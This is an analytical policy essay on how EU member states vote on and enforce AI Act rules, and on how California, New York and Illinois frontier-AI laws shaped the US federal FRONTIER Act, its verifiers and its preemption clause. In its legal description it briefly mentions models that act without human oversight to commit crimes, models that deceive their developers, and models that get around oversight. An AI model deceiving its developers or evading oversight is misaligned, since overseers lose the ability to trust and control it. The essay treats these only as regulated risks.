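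Member states began with a stronger position on AI systems, the products built on top of models. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act's rules for systems such as recruitment software. But the 2024 text gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems made by the same company as the general-purpose model underneath, such as a frontier developer's chatbot. It did not clearly exclude national authorities from overseeing those systems.

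The Digital Omnibus resolves that overlap largely in the Commission's favour by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for such systems. The governments negotiated exceptions that keep national authorities in charge in areas such as law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions. The Commission's November 2025 proposal also put AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines under the AI Office.

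This is a substantial change for frontier developers, because nearly all of them sell products that run on their own models. A national regulator that receives complaints about such a product must now refer many of them to Brussels. There are good reasons for the change. Without it, a company would face as many as 27 regulators over one chatbot, and few of them would have the expertise to examine it. Most governments also had not settled which authority would do the job.

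The member states agreed to this loss of power in a binding vote. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the Council approved the text on 29 June 2026, 13 days after the Parliament. It also describes the Board's new task of recommending common objectives for AI literacy, the training of staff to understand the systems they use. This task is useful, but it does little to make up for the loss of enforcement powers over frontier developers' products.

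### Where the governments' votes bind

The Council of the EU adopts and amends the AI Act together with the European Parliament. The Council needs a qualified majority to pass a text, which means at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states representing more than 35% of the population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against because it doesn't count toward the 15 states or the 65%.

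The four-state condition mattered during the negotiations on the Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, with about 47% of the EU's population, jointly opposed binding statutory duties for developers of foundation models (then the term for general-purpose models) and proposed codes of conduct instead. They could not have blocked the law by themselves, but the support of any fourth government, even Malta's, would have been enough. The final Act kept binding duties but let companies use codes of practice to show that they comply, so the three governments got part of what they wanted. All 27 member states endorsed the deal in February 2024.

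Only the Commission can propose an amendment, however, and ministers in the Council need unanimity to change a proposal against the Commission's wishes. If governments dislike how the Commission interprets the rules on frontier models, their binding vote is of no use until the Commission proposes a change to the law or a court intervenes.

The Council can also stop some rules that the Commission makes alone. The Act lets the Commission adjust the computing threshold for models with systemic risk through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend. The Council needs a qualified majority to object, so governments that dislike a new threshold need a large coalition to block it, and undecided governments help the Commission. In the Omnibus, the Parliament and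 the Council also empowered the Commission to use delegated acts to limit some of the Act's requirements where product-safety law already offers equal protection.

A committee of national officials, less visible than the Council, votes on the Commission's implementing acts, which set detailed rules for applying the law. Several of these matter for frontier models. The committee votes on the rules for setting up the Scientific Panel, for evaluating models under Article 92, and for proceedings that can end in a fine. A Commission official chairs the committee but does not vote.

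The committee votes by the Council's qualified majority, with three possible results. If a qualified majority is in favour, the Commission must adopt the act. If a qualified majority is against, the Commission may not adopt it, but can amend the draft or take it to an appeal committee. If there is no qualified majority either way, the committee has given no opinion, and the Commission may generally adopt the act unless at least 14 states oppose it. Without an opinion, the Commission also may not adopt certain kinds of act, including those that concern the protection of human health or safety, and governments might try to invoke that exception for rules on dangerous models.

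The split from the earlier example gives a different result in each place.

| Where the governments vote | What the text needs | 5 for, 6 against, 16 with no position | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Board, at a meeting | 14 votes | Fails with 5 | No advice |
| AI Board, in writing | 14 votes, with silence counted in favour | Passes with 21 | Advice that binds nobody |
| Council, on a law | 15 states with 65% of the population | Fails with 5 | The law stays as it is |
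| Committee on implementing acts, at a meeting | A qualified majority either way | No opinion | The Commission can usually adopt binding rules |

Like the Board, the committee treats silence as agreement when it votes in writing. But a single committee member can end the written procedure and force a meeting, while the Board's rules require 14. A small group of opponents is therefore better protected in the committee, which votes on rules that will bind companies, than on the Board. A government that cares about how the AI Office evaluates frontier models would do well to send its best-prepared official to the committee.

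### Does consensus make weak rules?

Critics often complain that when bodies like the Board write a text everyone can accept, it must be weak. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988). He compared programmes run jointly by Germany's federal and state governments with the farm policy of the European Community, the EU's predecessor. In both, the centre needed unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement from the member governments, and the old policy continued whenever they failed to agree. The Community could therefore keep paying for farm surpluses that many governments thought wasteful, because every reform hurt some government with a veto. Changing the decision rule required the same agreement, which made the problem hard to fix.

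George Tsebelis turned the idea into a general model in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is anyone whose consent a change requires. Suppose the law gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and three governments, whose ideal deadlines are 2, 5 and 12 days, must all agree on a new one. Each accepts any deadline closer to its ideal than 15 days is. The government that wants 12 days accepts anything between 9 and 15, and the other two accept that whole range too. If the strictest government writes the proposal, it can get a deadline of just over 9 days.

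Adding ten more governments with ideals between 2 and 12 days would change nothing, but adding one that wanted 20 days would block any reduction. The position of the most reluctant government therefore matters more than the number of members. The model's result of 9 days is still stricter than the 12 that the reluctant government wanted, which counts against the simple complaint about weak rules. That government accepts 9 days because it compares the proposal with the existing law. Whoever writes the proposal, which for EU legislation is the Commission, can take advantage of this.

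Tsebelis also concluded that officials and judges have more freedom to interpret laws that are hard to change, since legislators can seldom overrule them. This seems more important for frontier AI than his first conclusion. If the Commission reads a duty on frontier developers narrowly, reversing that reading by legislation takes a Commission proposal, a qualified majority in the Council and a majority in the Parliament. High voting thresholds may leave the text of the Act intact while the AI Office and the Court of Justice gain control over its meaning.

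Other researchers found EU rules much stricter than the trap would predict. Volker Eichener, who studied workplace safety in the 1990s, described highly protective directives and traced them partly to the Commission's drafting and the experts in its committees. In 1997, Christian Joerges and Jürgen Neyer reported that national delegates in EU food committees argued over evidence and sometimes revised their positions. Scharpf himself later gave more weight to what the Commission and the Court can do without the governments' agreement.

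Consensus can also work without giving each government a veto. Dorothee Heisenberg estimated in 2005 that the Council took roughly four fifths of its decisions by consensus, even where a qualified majority was enough. Governments that know they can lose a vote often settle for a small concession and join the majority. Similarly, a lone opponent on the AI Board can prevent consensus, but any supporter can then call a vote, and 14 governments can outvote the rest.

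The greater risk is that the Board will postpone decisions rather than dilute them. The minutes from March 2025 record several decisions by consensus, on matters such as the agenda and the terms of reference for sub-groups, and no formal vote. Members discussed a request for observer status from the secretariats of two European Parliament committees and decided to analyse it further. One meeting is limited evidence, but it fits a common pattern in which bodies that work by consensus put off divisive questions even when they could vote on them.

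The consequences of not agreeing seem to explain how quickly governments act better than the voting threshold does. The governments could let the reform of the Board's chair run late without much harm because the chair kept rotating. The same governments helped pass the Digital Omnibus in under eight months. Without it, the duties on high-risk AI systems would have begun in August 2026, before the technical standards and many national authorities were ready. Scharpf's theory explains this contrast fairly well, although the Omnibus also had far more political attention and lobbying behind it.

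In the Omnibus, the same governments, voting under the same procedure, loosened some rules and tightened others. The text postponed the high-risk duties and replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with one to support their training. It also banned AI systems made to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

For frontier models, a deadlocked Board favours the Commission. If the Board cannot agree on an opinion about an evaluation, the AI Office has still consulted it and can begin the evaluation. A government therefore gains very little by blocking an opinion in the hope of weaker advice, or by winning a vote for stricter enforcement.

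## How US state laws became the text of a federal bill

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Board for frontier rules. California wrote most of the wording that the FRONTIER Act bill shares with state law. New York and Illinois changed it and added to it, and two members of Congress then used it in the federal draft. Legislators who borrow a clause tend to keep its odd phrases, so readers can trace much of this borrowing by comparing the texts.

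### California's wording

The best-known number in these laws, a threshold of 10^26 training operations, appeared in a federal executive order before any state used it. President Joe Biden signed the order in October 2023, requiring companies to report on models trained with more than that number of operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but state legislators had already put the figure in their bills. California state senator Scott Wiener used it in SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024.

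Newsom then asked three experts to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener revised his next bill, SB 53, to reflect the report, and Newsom signed it that September.

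SB 53 kept the computing threshold but dropped the annual audit and the general duty of care. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

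Both the June draft and the July bill contain SB 53's phrase "including theft by false pretense". In SB 53, the phrase is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight and does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Theft by false pretense is a distinct form of theft in California's criminal law. A federal drafter starting from scratch would have had little reason to single it out, which makes the phrase especially easy to trace.

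### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53, so the act began as a rival to California's bill, with much heavier penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought most of it into line with California's law.

New York required large developers to maintain a current ownership filing with the state. It also kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The 2025 text started the 72 hours when a developer learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, and the July federal bill uses the same test.

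Illinois's SB 315 sets the same deadline and requires the same ownership filing as New York's law, but also requires an audit by an independent third party. Neither of the other two state laws requires such an audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Illinois legislature had passed the bill when the federal draft appeared in early June, but Governor JB Pritzker had not yet signed it.

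### The June draft and the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), on 4 June. The 269-page draft covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. On 23 July they introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill was developed "as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

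The table compares the two federal texts with the state laws. For most of the state provisions, it relies on the comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| Clause | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million revenue a year | Same | Same | Same | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending, both across three years |
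| Catastrophic risk | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion damage, in a single incident | Same | Same | Same figures, no single-incident limit | Same figures, in a single incident |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one | Same | Same | Same | Same, and it must meet federal minimum requirements |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
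| Outside checks | None | None | Third-party audit | Licensed verifier, twice a year | Yearly compliance audit, plus a licensed verifier for "very large" developers |
| Ownership filing | None | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation, each day counted separately | Same as June |

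Between June and July, the federal text moved closer to the state laws on most points where it had differed from them. The June draft had shortened California's definition of catastrophic risk, leaving out the words "single incident", so a model that helped criminals commit thousands of small thefts could have counted as catastrophic once the losses passed $1 billion. The July bill restored California's sentence almost word for word, along with two exclusions, one of which covers information that is already publicly accessible elsewhere.

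The sponsors also restored California's clause on models that deceive their developers. The June draft had instead counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as an incident, which might have covered every successful attempt to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

Both federal texts go further than state laws on stolen weights. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that state laws generally define an incident by actual harm, such as death or injury. If a foreign government copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would have to report the theft under the federal bill but probably not under SB 53. The federal version seems clearly better, because a report is most useful before anyone uses the stolen model.

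The July bill cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and also changed when the clock starts. Suppose engineers find strong signs of a theft on Monday and confirm it on Friday. Under the June draft, the company would have had 15 days from its discovery of the incident, arguably from Friday. Under the July bill, the clock would start on Monday if the signs supported a reasonable belief, so the report would be due on Thursday, before the engineers were sure. The company could amend the report later.

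The July bill left out some of the state provisions. SB 53 and the June draft both required a developer's framework to explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The July bill dropped that requirement, though it requires large developers to send the government regular summaries on internal use, as California does. The June draft also had a section protecting whistleblowers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan covers nine sections, and none is about whistleblowers.

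The penalties are harder to compare. Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the federal penalty may be softer because it limits a continuing violation to $1 million a day, while the state laws have no clear daily cap, but this seems doubtful as a general reading. A developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million under the federal bill. A California court would first have to decide whether the same delay was one violation or thirty. The federal wording also would not stop the government from charging a developer separately for a late framework and a missing incident report on the same day.

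### Parts with no state parent

The July bill's strongest power does not come from any of the three state laws. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days based on a preliminary determination, or a final order for up to 90 days based on a written finding. Renewing a final order would require a new written finding. Companies could seek an expedited hearing and then go to the federal courts in Washington. Each violation of an order could cost $10 million per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

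The ownership filing comes from New York and Illinois, but the federal version is unusually detailed. A privately held large developer would have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who did so in the previous five years. It could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current filing, and the penalty would be $10,000 for each day without one. The requirement is a little like a licence, except that the bill gives the official who receives the filing no general power to refuse it.

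Other changes seem intended to keep the bill in its sponsors' own committee. The June draft would have put the scheme in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it referred to national and international "standards". The July bill gives the job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, replaces "standards" with "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", and repeatedly uses "interstate or foreign commerce" in its definitions. Under House rules, the Science Committee handles standards, and the Energy and Commerce Committee handles interstate and foreign commerce. Both sponsors sit on Energy and Commerce, according to DLA Piper, and LegiScan shows that the bill was referred there first and to the Science Committee second.

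### The new size tiers

The June draft copied the states' revenue threshold for large developers and added another. A company counted as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates together had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The state laws apply a revenue test only to large developers. Under the draft, a startup could have raised billions of dollars and trained one of the world's most capable models without having any obligations, because its revenue was still too low.

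In the July bill, anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold is a frontier developer. The higher tiers depend on spending as well as revenue, including those of affiliates, over the previous 36 months. Two hypothetical companies that have both trained a frontier model illustrate the difference.

| Company | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Startup with $40 million revenue last year, $80 million over three years, and $1.5 billion AI spending over three years | Outside the rules | Large developer |
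| Software company with $600 million revenue a year and $700 million AI spending over three years | Large developer | Frontier developer with basic duties only |

The startup would newly need a framework, an annual audit and an ownership filing. The software company would keep only the duties that apply to everyone, such as transparency and incident reports. Spending is probably the better guide to danger, since a company that pays for several large training runs is likely to have more capable models than one that trained a single model to support an existing product. But the federal bill and the state laws no longer impose their stricter duties on the same companies, and the software company would still count as large under the California, New York and Illinois laws if they stayed in force.

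As with the computing threshold, the Under Secretary could raise the revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, and would have to review them at least every two years.

### Independent verification

The verifiers in the federal bill come from a separate line of ideas. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Governments would set the outcomes they wanted, and the regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them.

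California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a version of this. The state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, backed the bill, which did not pass that year.

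Virginia's legislature considered a licensing scheme for verifiers in 2026 but ended up with SB 384, which only directs a state commission to study one. Congress took up a scheme that neither legislature had enacted. This is an exception to the account in which states test policies and Congress adopts the ones that work.

Fathom (2026) says it "developed and championed" the verification model and calls the FRONTIER Act the most complete federal framework for it so far. Fathom probably influenced the bill, but it does not claim in this statement to have drafted the clauses. It also thanks the sponsors for accepting improvements "from across the field", which suggests that several groups contributed.

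The June draft combined this idea with the ordinary audit. A licensed verifier would have checked twice a year whether a large developer was complying with the law and whether its safeguards were good enough. The July bill separates the two tasks. Any qualified third party without a financial interest in the developer can do the annual compliance audit, which resembles the Illinois requirement. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", a phrase that was already in the audit clause of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

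The July bill would require only very large developers to have a licensed verifier. To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan setting out its tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find that the organisation was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

1. The verifier examines the developer's framework, risk monitoring and safeguards, with access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
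2. It sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate over the findings before the government sees them.
3. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations.
4. The verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
5. The developer files a summary of the findings, with that opinion, within 30 days of receiving the report.

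The verifier must file a supplementary report within seven days if new information overturns an earlier finding. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

The July bill also improved the scheme's timing. The June draft would have required developers to hire a licensed verifier within a year of enactment, even if none existed. Under the July bill, the requirement takes effect no sooner than a year after the government first licenses a verifier with the capacity to take on a client.

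The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is very loose. A verifier that expects a model to speed up medical research could accept a risk it would reject in a less useful model, and two honest verifiers could disagree widely about both the benefits and the risk. The developer also chooses and pays the verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and some agencies gave high ratings to very poor products. A developer could similarly look for the verifier most impressed by its model's benefits.

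Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that competing verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill partly supports this, because the government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fail to meet the standard. Unlike the June draft, the July text gives a defence to a verifier that identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer ignored. But catastrophes are rare, so years could pass before anyone learned that a verifier's methods were poor.

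Verifiers' legal liability is weaker still. The federal bill drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives makes a licensed verifier immune from suits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. SB 813 would have protected the developer instead, but the federal bill leaves the developer open to suit. This is better for victims, since the developer usually has far more money, but it means a careless verifier can lose little besides its licence.

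### Whether a joint body did this work

No body of states seems to have drafted, approved or maintained the shared text. The closest thing to an official drafting group was the panel of experts that Governor Newsom appointed to advise only California. The legislators' networks that might have done this work focused mainly on other subjects or arrived too late.

James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, started the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group in 2023. It grew to more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states, with a bipartisan steering committee. The Future of Privacy Forum convened the group's meetings and supplied staff support in its early years. The Forum is a nonprofit funded by foundations and corporate members, including large technology companies.

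The working group had no power to adopt a model law, but its members shared definitions and introduced related bills, most on automated decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. Colorado passed one in 2024. Maroney's bill failed in Connecticut that year, and Virginia's governor vetoed another in 2025. These bills share terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination", which suggests a loose network can spread wording between legislatures. But those terms do not appear in the frontier provisions. It is unclear whether the group still meets.

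The National Task Force on State AI Policy belongs to Future Caucus, a nonprofit network of younger lawmakers. Its co-chairs are Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, and Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative in Vermont, according to Broadband Breakfast. Fiefia was describing its work to reporters by October 2025 and was still co-chair in late November 2026. But by October 2025, California's SB 53 was already law and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act. The task force may have helped members compare notes on later bills, but it cannot have produced the California text, and there is little sign of a shared bill under its name.

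Copying by individual legislators explains the evidence better. Phrases move from one text to the next with small changes, and each legislature adds something its own members wanted. Members of Congress copied as well. DLA Piper found that the June draft's frontier provisions "borrow heavily" from the state laws, and listed 12 bipartisan bills in Congress that the draft also incorporated. Two of those came from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, but this gave him no control over the rest of the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he and his fellow co-chairs said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

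Developers also pushed for similar rules, though their influence is easier to see in New York than in Congress. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements in place of separate state duties. Technology companies preferred California's text to New York's first version, and Hochul's amendments adopted most of it. The July bill replaced California's 15-day deadline with New York's shorter one and added an annual audit for many companies that would have had none in California. If developers had controlled the bill, they would presumably have made neither change.

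Public comment seems to have shaped the July changes more. Trahan told Hendrix that the June draft was "an opening bid, not a final answer", and the sponsors invited responses from workers, researchers, startups, frontier labs, educators, civil society and, seventh on the list, state leaders. One endorsement that Capitol Releases published came from a critic of the June draft, who credited "substantial engagement and feedback" for the stronger bill. The process apparently worked quite well, since the text moved toward the state laws in seven weeks. But state legislators took part only as commenters, with no vote and no right to see the next version.

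California, New York and Illinois might have gained more by working through a joint council. If they had adopted a common text that way, the federal bill's sponsors would have had someone to negotiate with when they removed "single incident" or changed the size tiers. But the three legislatures could not agree even on a reporting deadline, and they might have taken years to settle a complete law. Without a council, the states got most of their wording into a federal bill within ten months of SB 53's signing, and a formal body would have struggled to match that speed.

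### Utah's HB 286

Copying was less successful in Utah. Fiefia's HB 286, which the White House called "unfixable", placed its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. Unlike SB 53, the bill also required a child protection plan for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach.

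The White House sent its letter, dated 12 February 2026, to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill died in the Senate even though a House committee had approved it without dissent, while Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it. Both accounts could be true if Fiefia gave up on the bill because Senate leaders would not advance it. Neither account mentions a floor vote against it.

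Party control is a better explanation for HB 286's failure than the bill's content, since similar provisions had already become law in California and New York. Democrats run the governments of all three states that enacted frontier laws, and a letter from a Republican White House has little influence there. Utah's Republican Senate leaders had much more reason to listen. Because the letter stopped HB 286, the sponsors of the federal bill could not point to a Republican state with much the same rules.

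A joint body could have made the letter easier to resist. Cullimore had to weigh a request from the White House against one member's bill. If a bipartisan council of states had recommended the text, he could have told the administration that Utah was following an agreement with other Republican legislatures. The task force Fiefia co-chaired was too new and informal to give Cullimore that argument.

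Despite the opposition, Fiefia won the Republican primary on 23 June, defeating a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5%, though AI may have been a minor issue in the race. He plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session. He told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Under that division, Congress would handle most of what HB 286 covers, while Utah would keep the bill's child protection plan.

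## What states keep once a national rule is adopted

California, New York and Illinois supplied much of the FRONTIER Act's wording, but the bill as introduced would bar all states from legislating in three areas. States would have no formal role in interpreting the federal rules, and they would share enforcement with the federal government, which could take over their cases. Trahan's November outline would restore much of the lost power to legislate.

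### What Section 9 closes to the states

Section 9 of the bill introduced in the U.S. House would bar states, cities and counties from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas. These are disclosures about catastrophic risk (such as safety frameworks and test results), outside assessments (including any duty to give an auditor access to weights or source code), and reports to a government body about safety incidents.

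States would keep four kinds of law. They could enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, such as those on fraud or negligence. They could regulate the businesses and people who use AI, for example through privacy or civil rights law, as long as they do not regulate how developers train, test or release a model. They could protect minors, and they could set conditions for the AI that their own agencies buy or use.

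The purchasing exception may be the most useful. Even if a state could no longer require developers to commission an audit every six months, it could still refuse to buy from those that didn't commission one that often. That condition would only affect companies that want the state's business, but an audit done to win a contract covers the same model that everyone else uses.

Section 9 does not mention laws that require developers to make their models safer. Read literally, it would stop a state from requiring a report on a dangerous model, but it might still let the state forbid the model's release or require reasonable care as SB 1047 would have done. Developers would argue in court that such laws obstruct the federal scheme, in which the Secretary of Commerce decides when to suspend a model, and they might well win. Without audits or reports, a state would also struggle to show that a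 company had broken a safety duty. Whistleblower protections also seem to fall outside the three areas, which matters because the July bill has none of its own.

In other respects the clause goes further than its stated purpose. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says it matches preemption to the functions that the Act takes over. But the ban on state incident reporting covers incidents "involving an AI model", whatever the model's size. If a state required the makers of diagnostic AI to report errors that injured patients, Section 9 could void that rule, even though the FRONTIER Act would place no duties on those companies unless they had trained a frontier model. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned in July that drafting problems could extend preemption in this way to laws protecting patients and consumers.

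The Under Secretary's power to raise the computing threshold adds to the uncertainty. If the threshold rose to 10^27 operations, a company whose largest model took 5 × 10^26 would have no federal duties. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so a state that wanted to require a safety framework from this company could argue that the company no longer poses a catastrophic risk and that Section 9 leaves its framework and audits to the states. The same argument would probably fail for incident reports, because the ban on state reporting rules does not depend on that definition.

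### Whether the existing state laws would survive

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), published by Lori Trahan's office in June, listed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws that the discussion draft would "federalize". A separate answer listed the laws the draft would preempt: California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires large AI services to watermark images, audio and video. A reader could easily conclude that the three frontier laws would survive.

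Under the June draft, states mostly would not have kept their frontier AI laws. The draft preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development of" a model, and DLA Piper notes that it defined development as whatever a developer does or directs before deployment. That definition covers much of what the state frontier laws regulate. To "federalize" a state law therefore meant copying its requirements into federal law and making developers answer to the federal version.

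Trahan's office was clearer about the July bill. Its summary describes Section 9 as "aimed at" closely related state laws and names the same three. Section 9 bars states from both adopting and enforcing such laws. Most likely, the three laws would stay on the books, but the states could no longer enforce their rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

California could dispute the meaning of "new". If it means "enacted after this Act", all three laws survive because they came first. If it means "additional to the federal duties", California could still enforce any duty that the federal bill duplicates. The ban on enforcement doesn't settle the question, since it could refer only to later laws. A court would probably reject the first reading, because the clause would then leave its main target, SB 53, in force. But a summary from one sponsor's office isn't law, and some judges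 give such documents no weight. Congress could prevent a lawsuit over the clause by deleting "new".

The July bill would leave more of AB 2013 in place than the June draft would. Section 9 covers disclosures about a model's training only if they relate to catastrophic risk, and California's training-data summaries mostly serve other purposes, such as showing whether a developer used copyrighted works. This kind of narrowing appears to have won some support. Hendrix lists Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, among the organisations that scrutinised the June preemption clause. The group later backed the July bill, according to a Trahan press release published by Capitol Releases.

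### From three years to permanent

The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause but made it permanent. The June draft would have ended preemption three years after enactment, which Lori Trahan's office presented as a way to force Congress to stay engaged. The transparency and audit duties would have expired at the same time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill has no expiry date for preemption or for those duties.

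People discussing the new bill still refer to the old limit. Keith reports that at the December panel Fiefia criticised a three-year preemption provision, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies even more strongly to a ban with no end date.

An expiry date would have given the states bargaining power. Companies that wanted preemption to continue after three years would have needed a new act of Congress, and states could have asked for something in return. Under permanent preemption, the states need a new act to end it.

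Preemption would also start before most of the federal duties. Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. The table shows the sequence if the bill were enacted on 1 July 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | States can no longer enforce their own rules in the three areas |
| By 28 December 2027 | The Under Secretary opens a channel for incident reports and writes the rules for frameworks and for licensing verifiers |
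| By 1 July 2028 | Existing large developers publish frameworks and hire compliance auditors |
| Up to a year after the first verifier gets a licence | Existing very large developers hire a verifier |

For up to a year, no American law would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, although California requires one today. Most would probably leave their current frameworks online, but a company that weakened or ignored its own would face no penalty under state or federal law. ARI argued that outside verification has the same problem, because the market for it will take years to set up while preemption would be immediate. Congress could easily fix this by delaying Section 9 in each area until the matching federal duty begins.

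### A state that wants more audits

According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan's outline of 19 November would turn this ceiling into a floor by overriding only weaker state laws. The outlet reported ten days later that the full text had still not been released. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

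Suppose a state requires every large frontier developer to commission a compliance audit every six months, twice as often as the federal bill does. Section 9 as introduced would void the requirement, because it concerns outside audits, targets AI developers and fits none of the four exceptions. If the federal rule were a minimum that states could exceed, the requirement would stand. A developer could use one of its two state audits to meet the federal duty, so the state law would add one audit a year.

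Small changes to the state's law give different results.

| State requirement | Section 9 as introduced | November outline |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every six months | Void | Stands |
| Audit every two years | Void | Gives way to the yearly federal audit |
| Audit every six months, by an auditor that may own shares in the developer | Void | Unclear |
| Audit every six months for companies that sell AI to state agencies | Stands | Stands |

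The third law requires more frequent audits than the federal bill but is looser on auditor independence, since the bill forbids the developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. If a court compared the two clause by clause, the developer would need two audits a year from an independent auditor. If the court compared them as a whole, it would have to decide whether frequency matters more than independence, and a developer could use that uncertainty to challenge almost any state law.

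Federal health privacy rules have used a floor for more than twenty years and handle this fairly well. They preserve individual provisions of state law that are "more stringent" and list what qualifies, such as giving patients greater access to their own records. Trahan's bill would need a similar list, or a named official to make the comparison. Without either, the floor could lead to as many lawsuits as the ceiling.

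More frequent state audits would make the most difference for developers in the middle tier, which would otherwise have an outside check only once a year. The audits would add less for the very large developers, because a licensed verifier would already report on them at least every six months and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

### California's clause on equivalent federal rules

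SB 53 already allows a federal rule to replace California's rule on incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and following that rule satisfies California's reporting duty. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law. The clause applies only to incident reporting, so California would still require the developer's framework and transparency reports.

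The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty would be a strong candidate, because its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days. The Office would still have to check whether the federal definition of an incident covers everything California's does.

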